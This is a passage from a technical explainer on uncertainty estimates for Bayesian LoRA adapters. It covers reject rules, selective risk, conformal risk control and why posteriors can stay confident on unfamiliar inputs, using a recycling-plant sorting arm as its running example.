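**Other modes of the posterior.** One adapter might distinguish glass from plastic by its highlights and another by its outline. If both fit the training photographs and the settings in between do not, the posterior has two peaks, or modes. Laplace-LoRA and Training-Free Bayesianization spread their samples around the one solution that training found. If that solution uses highlights, every sample would too. BLoB and ScalaBL do much the same, because the ELBO heavily penalizes a distribution for covering regions where the posterior is low, and a single Gaussian can't cover two peaks without covering the gap. DALorRA's switches only recombine the components of one trained adapter. The flow in Bayesian-LoRA could represent several peaks, but its training has no step that searches for them.

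An ensemble can reach separate modes because its members train independently. With LoRA, though, the members may stay close together because they share the same frozen weights and, since $B$ starts at zero, all begin as the same function. Samplawski and colleagues found that samples from BLoB, ScalaBL and Training-Free Bayesianization often did better than an ensemble, so either missing the other modes did little harm on those tasks or the ensembles weren't reaching them either.

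Independent Gaussians can't represent correlations between weights, which can make a model overconfident. Suppose two weights $a$ and $b$ each have a prior variance of 1, and the training data constrain only their sum, with a precision (one over the variance) of 99. The data don't constrain the difference $a - b$, because $a$ can rise if $b$ falls by the same amount. In the true posterior, the standard deviation of the difference therefore stays at its prior value of 1.41. The best independent Gaussians under the ELBO give each weight a variance of 1/100, which reduces that standard deviation to 0.14. If a new photograph's logit depends only on the difference, the model will underestimate the logit's standard deviation by a factor of ten.

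BLoB makes this assumption about the entries of $A$, and ScalaBL about the entries of $s$. It is somewhat milder than it sounds for BLoB, since all the weights in one column of $W$ depend on the same entries of $A$:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(W_{ij}, W_{i'j}) = \sum_{k=1}^{r} B_{ik} B_{i'k} \Omega_{kj}^2$$

Weights in different columns or different layers remain independent. Laplace-LoRA approximates the correlations within each adapter matrix and ignores those between matrices, including those between an $A$ and its paired $B$.

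All of these methods treat the frozen weights $W_0$ as certain. Yang and colleagues' adapter has about six million weights in a model of seven billion, so more than 99.9% of the model has no uncertainty attached to it. Adapters usually sit only on the output layer and on two of the projections in each attention layer (the part of the network that relates one piece of the input to another). Even in those layers, noise in $A$ or between $B$ and $A$ can change the output only along the $r$ columns of $B$, which are 8 directions out of 4,096.

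If the pretrained model has nearly identical features for frosted glass and frosted plastic, every posterior sample starts from those features. All ten samples may then classify a plastic bottle as glass, in which case all four uncertainty scores will be low.

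## How good an uncertainty estimate must be before a system acts on it

How accurate an uncertainty estimate must be depends on how much harm mistakes and deferrals do, and on how engineers set the threshold for acting. If they calculate the threshold from those harms, the model's probabilities must be accurate, at least near the threshold. If they tune it on labelled items, the score only has to generally rank errors as more uncertain than correct answers, but they need enough labelled items, and those items must resemble what the system will encounter later.

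### Chow's rule

Suppose that leaving an item for the person at the end of the belt costs 1 unit, dropping it in the wrong bin costs 20, and a correct pick costs nothing. Write $C_d$ for the cost of deferral, $C_e$ for the cost of an error and $p(x)$ for the probability that the classifier's answer on photograph $x$ is wrong. Acting then costs $p(x)\,C_e$ on average, so the arm should act when

$$p(x)\,C_e \le C_d, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p(x) \le \frac{C_d}{C_e} = \frac{1}{20} = 5\%$$

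In 1970, Chow published a reject rule, which determines when a classifier should defer instead of answering. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the rule for any table of losses. The system chooses the answer with the lowest expected loss, and defers if that loss exceeds the loss from deferring.

The cost of deferral has to include the fallback's mistakes. If the person missorts 2% of the items, deferral costs 1 + 0.02 × 20 = 1.4 and the threshold rises to 7%. If they missort 10% of scratched items, the threshold for those items rises to 15%.

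Now suppose the classifier is overconfident and estimates a 4% chance of error when the true chance is 15%. The arm acts because the expected loss appears to be 0.8, but it is actually 3, which is 2 units more than the loss from deferring. If the classifier instead estimates 15% when the true chance is 4%, the arm defers and loses 1 unit, only 0.2 more than the expected loss from acting. With these values, overconfidence can add up to 19 units of loss on an item, while underconfidence can add at most 1.

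Many wrong probabilities do no harm. If the classifier's estimate is 1% and the true probability is 4%, the arm acts either way, because both are below the 5% threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) bases a method on this fact, since applying Chow's rule requires only determining which side of the threshold each case falls on. ECE is therefore a rough guide to how well a gate will work, because it averages errors over the whole range of confidence, including regions far from 5%.

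*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. If the stated error probabilities were right for glass but four times too low for plastic, thresholds of 5% for glass and 1.25% for plastic would both correspond to a true error probability of 5%.

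### What a whole gate costs

Averaging over all items gives the expected cost of a gate in terms of its coverage $\phi$ and selective risk $R$:

$$\text{cost per item} = \phi R\, C_e + (1 - \phi)\, C_d$$

Applied to the ten labelled items from the plant's earlier test, the formula gives:

| Act when the score is at most | Coverage | Selective risk | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| (never act) | 0% | – | 1.0 |
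| 0.04 | 30% | 0% | 0.7 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 25% | 2.6 |
| 0.10 | 50% | 20% | 2.5 |
| 0.20 | 80% | 25% | 4.2 |
| (always act) | 100% | 30% | 6.0 |

Chow's threshold of 0.05 does worse than a switched-off arm, because item 4 has a score of exactly 0.05 and its label is wrong. A well-calibrated classifier could also make this error by chance, so ten items are too few to show whether 0.04 is the better threshold.

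The formula also shows that a gate beats deferring everything only if its selective risk is below $C_d/C_e$, or 5%. Chow's threshold is also 5%, but it applies to each item separately, whereas selective risk is an average over all the items on which the arm acts. Suppose the engineers ask for as many picks as possible with at most 5% errors among them. If the error rate reaches 5%, the cost per item is $\phi \times 0.05 \times 20 + (1 - \phi) = 1$, the same as leaving the arm switched off. Very safe items lower the average, which lets the gate accept items whose own chance of error is well above 5%, and deferring each of those would have cost less.

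If the loss from each outcome is known, it makes more sense to minimize loss directly, but often it isn't known. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of disengaging an autopilot, where the loss from either outcome is hard to quantify and a limit on selective risk may be the best anyone can specify.

### Calibration and ranking

Franc and colleagues compare three goals for a gate: lowest expected cost, highest coverage within a limit on selective risk, and lowest selective risk at a required coverage. They prove that for all three, the best gate accepts inputs with true expected loss up to some cut-off. Any score that ranks inputs in the same order as their true expected loss can produce the same gate with a suitable threshold, even if its values can't be interpreted as probabilities.

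Calibration alone isn't enough for gating. Suppose a classifier is right 70% of the time and gives every item a confidence of 0.70. On the ten test items, its ECE would be zero and its NLL 0.61, both better than the real classifier's 0.165 and 0.65. But with identical scores, the gate can only accept every item or none. Conversely, an uncertainty score could rank items perfectly but never rise above 0.01. A threshold calculated from the costs would then make the arm act on everything, while one tuned on labelled items would produce an excellent gate.

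Temperature scaling left the order of the ten test items unchanged, and the same holds for any two-class problem. If the logits differ by $\Delta$, the confidence at temperature $T$ is

$$s_T = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

which increases with $\Delta$ whatever the temperature. With three or more classes the order can change. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give an example with logits of (−2, −3, −3) for one input and (0, −0.1, −3) for another. At $T = 1$ their confidences are 0.576 and 0.512, and at $T = 3$ they are 0.411 and 0.428.

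Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are very rare because two inputs have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. That argument seems insufficient, because these two inputs swap at a temperature of about 1.7 and stay swapped at every higher one. The relevant count is therefore the number of pairs that cross anywhere between 1 and the chosen temperature. Their experiments are better evidence. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, temperature scaling lowered ECE for three different networks and left the quality of the gate almost unchanged.

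Averaging over a posterior can reorder items even with two classes. In the Laplace example, two photographs had the same logit but ended up with confidences of 0.88 and 0.77. Early experiments have given conflicting results on whether the new order is better. Rabanser and Papernot fine-tuned five LoRA copies of Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, and the ensemble improved both calibration and ranking on two sets of multiple-choice questions. But when Geifman and El-Yaniv tried Monte Carlo dropout on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it ranked errors much worse than the same network's ordinary confidence did. At 60% coverage, the error rate was over 20% with dropout and 10% without. This may be because their dropout score was the variance across passes, which ignores ambiguity on which all the passes agree.

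### How many labelled items a guarantee takes

A threshold that looks good on a test set may owe something to luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore attach a certificate to the gate, an upper bound on its selective risk that holds with a chosen probability. If the arm acts on $m$ test items and gets $k$ wrong, the bound $b$ solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{m}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{m-j} = \delta$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer errors if the true error rate were $b$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the certificate holds with 95% confidence.

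If there are no errors, the equation reduces to $(1-b)^m = \delta$. A bound of 1% then requires 299 accepted items with no mistakes, and a bound of 0.1% requires 2,995. With one mistake, the 1% bound requires 473 items. The gate with a threshold of 0.04, which looked best in the table above, acted on three items, all correctly, so its certified upper bound on the error rate would be 63%.

These counts include only the items on which the arm acts, so at 50% coverage the plant would need about 600 labelled photographs for the 1% bound, all from outside the training set. It fine-tuned the classifier on only a few hundred. A team that uses Bayesian fine-tuning because it has few labels will probably also have too few to certify a tight bound.

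Trying several thresholds and keeping the best also raises the risk of relying on a wrong bound. If each of ten bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 50%. Geifman and El-Yaniv search for the threshold by repeated halving, which takes about $\log_2 m$ steps on $m$ labelled items, and divide $\delta$ by the number of steps. With 1,000 labelled items there are ten steps, and certifying an error rate of at most 1% takes 528 accepted items instead of 299, even if none of them is wrong. The engineers could avoid the correction by choosing the threshold on one set of items and certifying it on another, but that also uses labels.

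With enough data, the certified limit on the error rate is close to the actual error rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 labelled images from the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10 and a network with 93.5% accuracy. They asked for an error rate of at most 1% with 99.9% confidence. On another 5,000 images, the gate accepted 78.6%, and the network misclassified 0.92% of those. The certificate is valid for any score, even one that ranks errors badly, but a poor score may not reach the target at any useful coverage.

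### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control offers a guarantee on average instead of with a stated confidence. It starts from a loss between 0 and 1 that can only fall as the gate becomes stricter. One such loss is 1 when the arm acts wrongly and 0 otherwise, including when it defers. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, describes the standard procedure, which chooses the smallest $\theta$ that satisfies

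$$\frac{1 + \ell_1(\theta) + \dots + \ell_n(\theta)}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

Here $\theta$ is the confidence above which the arm acts, $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss on calibration item $i$, $n$ is the number of labelled calibration items and $\alpha$ is the limit on expected loss. The procedure picks the lowest $\theta$ that would stay within the limit even if the next item were a mistake. With 999 items and a limit of 1%, that is the lowest $\theta$ with at most nine wrong picks.

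The smallest calibration set that works for 1% has 99 items, with no wrong picks among them. It can be smaller than the 299 above because the guarantee is weaker in two ways. First, the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new items, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows. Across many plants, the gates would meet the limit on average, but any one plant could exceed it if its calibration set happened to contain unusually few errors. Second, the limit applies to wrong picks as a share of all items on the belt. If the arm acts on a tenth of the items, wrong picks on 1% of all items are 10% of the arm's picks.

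The procedure can't simply switch to selective risk, because a stricter gate can raise it. In the table above, lowering the threshold from 0.10 to 0.05 raises selective risk from 20% to 25%, because it removes a correct pick. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which introduced the procedure, gives an example where the procedure fails badly for a loss that can go up as well as down.

Angelopoulos repairs the guarantee by measuring how stable the threshold is. Rank the calibration items and the new item by confidence, and let $K$ be the largest number of places by which the threshold moves when any one of them drops out. The most permissive gate that meets the limit $\alpha$ on the calibration items can then exceed it by at most

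$$\frac{2\max(\alpha,\, 1-\alpha)\; E[K]}{n+1}$$

in expected loss, where the loss is 1 for a wrong pick, 0 for a correct one and $\alpha$ for a deferral. Dividing by coverage converts this into selective risk. With 999 items, a limit of 5% and coverage of 50%, an average $K$ of 3 would allow a selective risk of 6.1%, and an average $K$ of 50 would allow 24%. When a score ranks errors well, the error rate crosses the limit cleanly at one place in the list and $K$ should be small. Good ranking thus makes the guarantee tighter as well as the gate better.

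Other versions restrict the choice to a fixed list of thresholds. The extra risk then grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, as *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows, and shrinks as the calibration set grows. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) also includes a known cost of deferral, which is closer to the decision the plant faces. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses one threshold to accept or defer and a second to decide how many labels the answer may contain. The second threshold is of little use to the arm, which needs a single label for each item and can't act on "glass or plastic".

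### When new items differ from the calibration items

All these conformal guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that the calibration items and the new item were equally likely to arrive in any order. Geifman and El-Yaniv make the slightly stronger assumption that the items are independent draws from one distribution. If the plant replaces its lamp after calibration, neither assumption holds, because the calibration photographs were taken under the old lamp and every new photograph is taken under the new one.

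Even a change in the mix of items can raise selective risk. Suppose the arm is wrong on 1% of the bottles and 10% of the food trays that it picks up, and trays make up a tenth of its picks. Its selective risk is 1.9%. If a new customer raises the share of trays to half, selective risk rises to 5.5%, even though the model, the threshold and the error rate on each kind of item are unchanged. The same can happen when a clinic adopts another clinic's threshold, because the two may see a different mix of patients.

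Chow's rule has an advantage here in principle, because 5% would remain the correct threshold for any mix of photographs if the model's probability of error were right for each one. A good ECE doesn't show that the probabilities are right for each photograph, since a model can be overconfident on trays and underconfident on bottles and still look calibrated on the old mix. A threshold that stays correct when the mix changes is the strongest theoretical reason to want a better posterior instead of a better-tuned threshold, but it requires far more accurate error probabilities than benchmarks usually test for.

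*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the conformal guarantee to data that aren't exchangeable. Any method that does this must assume something about how the new items relate to the old ones, because the old items alone can't rule out that every confident answer on the new ones will be wrong.

### Why real gates fall short of an ideal one

Rabanser and Papernot compare a gate with an oracle that accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. For a model with overall accuracy $a$, the oracle's accuracy at coverage $c$ is $\min(1, a/c)$. The plant's classifier has an accuracy of 70%, so at 50% coverage the oracle would make no mistakes. The real gate is right on 80% of its picks, which leaves a gap of 20 points. They break the gap down into five sources:

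$$\text{gap}(c) \le \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}$$

| Term | Cause | Example at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | The input doesn't determine the answer | A photograph too blurred for anyone to label |
| Approximation error | The model is worse than the best possible classifier | A small network that misses fine texture |
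| Ranking error | The score puts likely mistakes ahead of likely successes | High confidence on unfamiliar trays |
| Statistical noise | The test set is small | Ten test items |
| Everything else | Incomplete training, or a shift in the data | A new lamp |

Ranking error is the difference in accuracy between the items that the gate should have accepted and those that it did accept. Suppose four items have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 of being classified correctly, and the gate accepts the first and the last. Those two average 0.795 and the best pair averages 0.97, so the ranking error is 0.175. A Bayesian adapter might reduce ranking error, and it might also reduce approximation error if averaging makes the answers more accurate, but it can't reduce error caused by a poor input, such as a blurred photograph.

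The published formula for approximation error mistakenly compares the model's chance of being right with the probability of class 1 instead of the probability of the more likely class. Suppose every photograph has a 40% chance of showing glass, which is class 1, and the model always answers "glass". The formula gives an approximation error of zero, the Bayes noise is 0.4 and the ranking error is zero, yet the gap at 40% coverage is 0.6, so the stated bound is false in this case. If the formula uses the more likely class, approximation error and Bayes noise add up to the gate's whole error rate. That rate is always at least as large as the gap, so the bound no longer needs the ranking term. The breakdown is therefore more useful for identifying what causes the gap than for calculating a bound on it.

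It does fit the experiments as a list. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, the average gap over all coverages was 0.107 for Gemma 3 4B and 0.082 for the 12-billion-parameter version. The smaller model's gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the "noisiest" quarter. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the difference to Bayes noise. But they sorted the questions by how much humans and language models agreed on the answers, so the noisy quarter probably also contains questions that are clear but hard.

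The experiments on shift used CIFAR-10C, which applies fifteen kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and pixelation, to CIFAR-10 images at five levels of severity. They also used Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting cancer in which the test images come from a different hospital than the training images. The gap was wider under shift on both datasets, and on CIFAR-10C it grew with severity. A gate is clearly less effective in these conditions, but the ranking hasn't necessarily got worse, because the gap can widen just because the model makes more mistakes. At 50% coverage, a score that ranks items at random has a gap equal to the model's error rate, which is 5 points at 95% accuracy and 30 points at 70%.

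To test whether a score leaves room for improvement, they also trained a small network to predict the classifier's mistakes from its internal features, and compared it with the classifier's own confidence. On CIFAR-10 the small network was hardly better. On CIFAR-100 and a set of car photographs it was much better for single networks with standard training, but not for ensembles of five. Such an error predictor could serve as the gate's score. Franc and colleagues train scores for that purpose, and one of these runs in a single pass, so it is another alternative to a posterior that needs little compute.

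### When one mistake costs more than another

The calculations so far use a cost of 20 for every wrong bin. Suppose instead that plastic in the glass bin ruins a batch and costs 20, while glass in the plastic bin costs only 2. With a deferral cost of 1, the arm should use the glass bin when the probability of glass is at least 95%, use the plastic bin when it is at most 50%, and defer in between. An item with a 70% chance of being plastic should therefore go into the plastic bin, and one with a 70% chance of being glass should go to the person. Entropy and largest probability are identical for these two items, so no threshold on either score can separate them. Rabanser and Papernot's breakdown has the same limitation because it counts all errors equally.

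Mutual information also adds up disagreement over all classes. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, split it into one part for each class:

$$C_k = \frac{\sigma_k^2}{2\mu_k}$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k^2$ are the mean and variance of the probability of class $k$ across posterior samples. The parts add up approximately to the mutual information. Dividing by the mean keeps rare classes visible, since the variance of a probability near zero is always small.

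The test used a Bayesian network with 30 posterior samples on 39,970 retinal photographs graded for diabetic damage. Two of the four grades call for treatment. The table shows how often the network classified a case needing treatment as safe when the gate accepted 80% of the photographs.

| Score for the gate | Severe cases classified as safe |
|---|---|
| One minus the largest probability | 43.9% |
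| Entropy | 40.1% |
| Mutual information | 33.9% |
| Largest $C_k$ among the severe grades | 30.2% |

Focusing the score on the costly classes helped, but the gate still passed three in ten severe cases as safe, which makes it far from usable. Mutual information also beat entropy in this test, which counts only one kind of mistake. A gate based on mutual information picked the riskier item in the earlier example, but that example counted all mistakes equally, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

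The class-specific score's advantage over mutual information depended on how the posterior was approximated. With the learned posterior, the miss rate averaged over all coverages was 0.285 for the class-specific score and 0.436 for mutual information. With Monte Carlo dropout instead, the rates were 0.419 and 0.425. A different score, which detects samples that shift probability between a safe and a severe grade, did best with dropout.

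A separate test is more worrying for adapters. Toure and Stephens replaced some training labels at random, which should raise aleatoric uncertainty and leave epistemic uncertainty roughly unchanged. In networks trained from scratch with a low-rank Gaussian posterior over all their weights, the relative rise in epistemic uncertainty was less than a twentieth of the rise in aleatoric uncertainty. With a frozen pretrained network and a Bayesian final part, the rise in epistemic uncertainty was 0.7 to 2 times the rise in aleatoric uncertainty. LoRA falls somewhere between these two cases, since it freezes the pretrained weights but changes the features inside the network.

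Toure and Stephens compared ten scores on the retina photographs but left out the one that follows most directly from Chow's rule. To compute it, a system multiplies the predicted probability of each severe grade by the loss from missing that grade, then adds the results. It defers when the total exceeds the loss from a referral. This score needs only the averaged probabilities, which standard LoRA can estimate in one pass.

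## Why a posterior can stay confident on unfamiliar inputs

The usual argument for a Bayesian gate is that posterior samples should disagree more on inputs unlike the training data. This requires the method to put enough noise on weights that the training data don't constrain, and the model's output on the new input to depend on those weights. Often one of these conditions fails.

### What a new input does inside one layer

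Take one adapted layer and put independent Gaussian noise on every entry of $A$, as BLoB does. Output $i$ of the layer is

$$h_i = (W_0x)_i + \sum_j B_{ij} \sum_k A_{jk}\,x_k$$

Only the entries of $A$ are random. Independent variances add up, and multiplying a random number by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant. If $\sigma_{jk}$ is the standard deviation of $A_{jk}$, then

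$$\mathrm{Var}(h_i) = \sum_j B_{ij}^2 \sum_k \sigma_{jk}^2\, x_k^2$$

A novel input therefore raises the variance only if $x_k$ is large where $\sigma_{jk}$ is large, for some component $j$ whose $B_{ij}$ isn't close to zero.

Suppose the recycling plant's adapter has two components and one output, the logit for glass. It receives three features of each photograph, and no training photograph showed metallic sheen.

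| | $\sigma$: sharp edges | $\sigma$: gloss | $\sigma$: metallic sheen | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Component 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The prior had a standard deviation of 0.5 for every weight. Training narrowed the distributions of only the two weights that affected the model's answers. Every weight in component 2 still has its prior distribution, because with $B = 0$ the component has no effect on the output. Suppose several items have a mean logit of 3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95 for glass.

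| Item | Features | Variance of logit | Averaged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass bottle | (1, 1, 0) | 0.08 | 0.95 |
| Ceramic cup | (0.8, 0.9, 0) | 0.06 | 0.95 |
| Battery | (1, 0, 2) | 4.04 | 0.87 |
| Battery, if $B$ were 0.1 in component 1 | (1, 0, 2) | 0.01 | 0.95 |

At the plant's threshold of 0.10, the arm leaves the battery alone and picks up the cup. The model never trained on either class, but the cup has only familiar features, and its variance is slightly lower than a real bottle's.

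Larger inputs also get more variance, whether or not they are novel. This matters less in a transformer, because most current designs rescale the inputs to each attention layer to roughly the same length. A novel input then gets more variance only if it is larger on features with large $\sigma$ and smaller on features with small $\sigma$.

Training-Free Bayesianization has no such features. The singular values of $B = U\,\mathrm{diag}(d)\,V^\top$ cancel out of its noise, which leaves

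$$\mathrm{Var}(h_i) = \sigma_q^2\, \|x\|^2 \sum_j U_{ij}^2$$

This layer's noise depends on the input only through its length. If lengths are about equal, the layer adds about as much noise for a battery as for a bottle, and any extra disagreement has to come from how sensitive the rest of the network is to that noise. ScalaBL and DALorRA instead randomly scale or switch the components of $Ax$, so the layer adds no noise for an input with $Ax = 0$.

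### Weights that stay at their prior

The usual argument does work for the battery, because the weights for metallic sheen never moved from their prior. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, showed that weights left at their prior can reduce accuracy. They sampled weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a very slow method that follows the true posterior closely. On clean CIFAR-10 photographs, the Bayesian average was over 5 points more accurate than the same network with one set of weights. On heavily pixelated versions, the Bayesian average was 44% accurate, while the single set was 69% accurate.

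Their explanation starts from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which the corner pixels are always black, with value zero. A weight $w$ on such a pixel never affects a training prediction. If it is independent of the other weights under the prior, Bayes' rule leaves it unchanged:

$$p(w \mid D) = p(w)$$

When noise brightens the corner of a test image, each posterior sample multiplies that brightness by a different random weight $w$. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights pushes $w$ to zero, so the network ignores the corner. Likewise, if some weighted sum of pixels is constant across the training set, the weights keep their prior distribution in that direction. To test this, Izmailov and colleagues added noise to test digits along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. The Bayesian average lost accuracy, but the single network trained the ordinary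 way lost hardly any.

Izmailov and colleagues measured accuracy, and the implications for a gate are more mixed. The samples disagree on the shifted images, so a gate would probably defer, even though an ordinary network gets 69% of those images right. Detecting the disagreement also takes enough samples. If an unfamiliar feature is so strong that each sample confidently picks one of two classes at random, two samples will agree half of the time and four samples will all agree one time in eight.

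The size of the training set also matters, because some directions are constant by chance in a very small one. With 50 training digits, the Bayesian average had 53% accuracy and the single network had 66%. With 1,000, both had 90%.

This problem applies only partly to adapters. The weights that multiply raw pixels usually belong to the frozen model and have no distribution, while the adapter takes the pretrained model's internal features as input. Izmailov and colleagues argue that their reasoning extends to inner layers, but they experimented on small networks trained from scratch. An adapter can certainly have enough unconstrained directions for the effect to occur. If an adapter on the output layer takes one vector of 4,096 features per photograph, 300 photographs span at most 300 directions and leave at least 3,796 unconstrained.

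The methods treat those free directions differently. BLoB's noise is independent for each weight, so a weight returns to its prior only if its own feature is almost always zero in training. An unseen combination of active features doesn't have this effect. When Izmailov and colleagues tested independent Gaussians on noisy digits, accuracy was 62.5%, compared with 43.2% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 70.6% for the single network. Independence protected accuracy, but presumably by suppressing the disagreement that a gate would use.

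Laplace-LoRA keeps correlations within each matrix, so it can leave unseen directions at the prior variance of $1/\lambda$. It also treats the logits as linear in the weights, which keeps their mean at the trained adapter's value. Izmailov and colleagues point out that this is why models linear in their weights mostly avoid the loss of accuracy. In theory, Laplace-LoRA is therefore the best suited of these methods to unfamiliar inputs. But its uncertainty on them depends on $\lambda$, which the method sets to fit the familiar photographs.

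### Label uncertainty and novelty

A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as a dog if the airplane shares a feature that distinguishes dogs from cats. This is the central example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, by Li, Lu and colleagues (2025). Label uncertainty is uncertainty about which of the known labels applies. Training on cats and dogs does not train a model to tell whether any of them applies, which is what detecting semantic novelty requires.

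Li and colleagues found that uncertainty scores err in both directions. Some ordinary ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so the right label is unclear although the image is familiar. Uncertainty scores separated these photographs from images of novel classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The researchers also set thresholds for 14 image classifiers to accept 95% of familiar images, and these thresholds accepted over 60% of novel images on average.

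They found the same with BART, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Over 92% of examples from a question-answering dataset were classed as familiar, as were over 95% from SNLI, another collection of sentence pairs. The SNLI result is weaker evidence against a gate because SNLI has the same three possible answers as the training task, so accepting its examples may have been right. Deferring on a photograph with several objects may also be right. The objection to a gate is strongest when none of the available answers is correct.

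Sometimes a network's features don't separate unfamiliar inputs from the training data. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A score based on distance from the training features had an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance, because the features for dogs largely overlapped with those for cats. An adapter on a frozen model would inherit this problem.

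Li and colleagues argue that Bayesian methods can't detect unfamiliar inputs by isolating epistemic uncertainty. With unlimited training data from the familiar classes, the posterior would narrow to a point and models sampled from it would make the same prediction on every input, even though novel inputs would be as common as before. To illustrate this, they fitted a Laplace approximation to the last layer of a network that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, novelty detection got worse and approached the performance of a single set of weights.

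Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a counterexample to the general version of this argument. In a version adapted to the plant, every training photograph shows a clear item. Frosted items in this town are either all glass or all plastic, with even odds, and clear items provide no evidence about which. However many clear items the engineers label, the exact posterior keeps one bit of epistemic uncertainty about frosted ones. A single labelled frosted item removes it. Li and colleagues' argument therefore needs the assumption that familiar data eventually determine every weight that a novel input uses. This is plausible for a small final layer on fixed features, but less so for a model with many weights that the training data never affect.

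Ensembles don't reproduce the exact posterior here. Young proves that when training drives all members towards the same best predictor, their disagreement falls to zero while the true uncertainty does not change. In Young's experiments, the disagreement fell by three orders of magnitude. When the members fit one fixed dataset exactly, their disagreement away from the data comes from their random starting weights, whose scale the engineer sets.

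LoRA ensembles probably resemble the second case. Plain gradient descent changes $A$ only along directions present in the training inputs, so without a penalty on large weights, each member keeps its random initial values along all other directions. The members' predictions would therefore differ when an input has a metallic sheen, by an amount that depends on how the software initializes $A$. The sheen would affect standard LoRA's predictions just as randomly, but there would be no second model to compare them with.

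### Disagreement shrinks in larger models

In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) trained ensembles of ten networks, and networks with Monte Carlo dropout, at many sizes and with varying amounts of data. On MNIST, epistemic uncertainty fell as the networks grew, even though a larger network can fit the same data in more ways and its posterior samples ought to disagree more. On CIFAR-10, epistemic uncertainty was low in large networks trained on little data, where they had expected a peak. In that region, using it to tell photographs of house numbers from the familiar CIFAR-10 classes worked worse than chance.

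The result is worrying for fine-tuning, which also combines a large model with little data. But these networks had no pretraining and all of their weights were trained, so they are only roughly comparable to fine-tuned models.

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposed that averaging explains this confidence. The average predictions of several ensembles differ less as the ensembles grow, because they all approach the same value. Kirsch demonstrated this with 24 networks divided into larger and larger groups. A wide network may average over many internal parts in a similar way, which would make independently trained wide networks agree. The evidence that wide networks do this is suggestive. For example, Kirsch split one wide network into ten smaller ones that disagreed about as much as a real ensemble.

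Less disagreement doesn't always make uncertainty worse at ranking unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones. In Kirsch's tests on MNIST, epistemic uncertainty fell as networks got wider, but the AUROC for distinguishing digits from pictures of clothing rose slightly. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, found the same pattern in image classifiers of 4 to 41 million parameters. In the largest, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20%, yet novelty detection improved. A gate on such a score could still work, but only if engineers lower its threshold for each larger model.

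Christensen and colleagues trace part of the collapse to the number of posterior samples. Suppose the averaged confidence in a two-class problem is 0.95, for a total uncertainty of 0.29 bits. With 20 samples, all of that could be epistemic, because 19 samples could be certain of glass and one of plastic. Two samples can't produce that average by contradicting each other completely. The most they can do is for one to say 1.0 and the other 0.9. The largest possible mutual information at this average is:

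| Posterior samples | Largest mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.29 |

A gate that has time for only two passes therefore gets almost no separate epistemic signal when average confidence is high, which is when it lets the arm act. In their experiments, adding ensemble members improved novelty detection, but the aleatoric part of the uncertainty often detected novel classes better than the epistemic part did.

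The largest test on language models is more encouraging, though not for adapters. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) compared models that mostly differed in their random seeds or training recipes. Disagreement fell slowly, by 17% to 37% for each tenfold increase in size. Errors shared by all members, which an ensemble cannot detect, fell faster, so disagreement accounted for a growing share of the avoidable error. Disagreement was also higher on specialized material such as chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checkable proofs than on ordinary web text. Evidently, disagreement between separately trained models can help detect some kinds of unfamiliar input.

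Adapters trained from the same model share most of their training history. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small character-level models along a common path for 62.5% of the training budget and then let them diverge. By their fitted formula, this shared training removes about 70% of the disagreement between fully independent models. Pairs of LoRA adapters trained from the same point disagreed only a quarter to half as much as the models that diverged there, which leaves roughly 8% to 15% of the original disagreement. Raising the rank increased disagreement, but even with a rank of half the layer's width, adapters disagreed less than half as much as models that updated all their weights. The task was predicting the next character, so an adapted classifier may behave differently.

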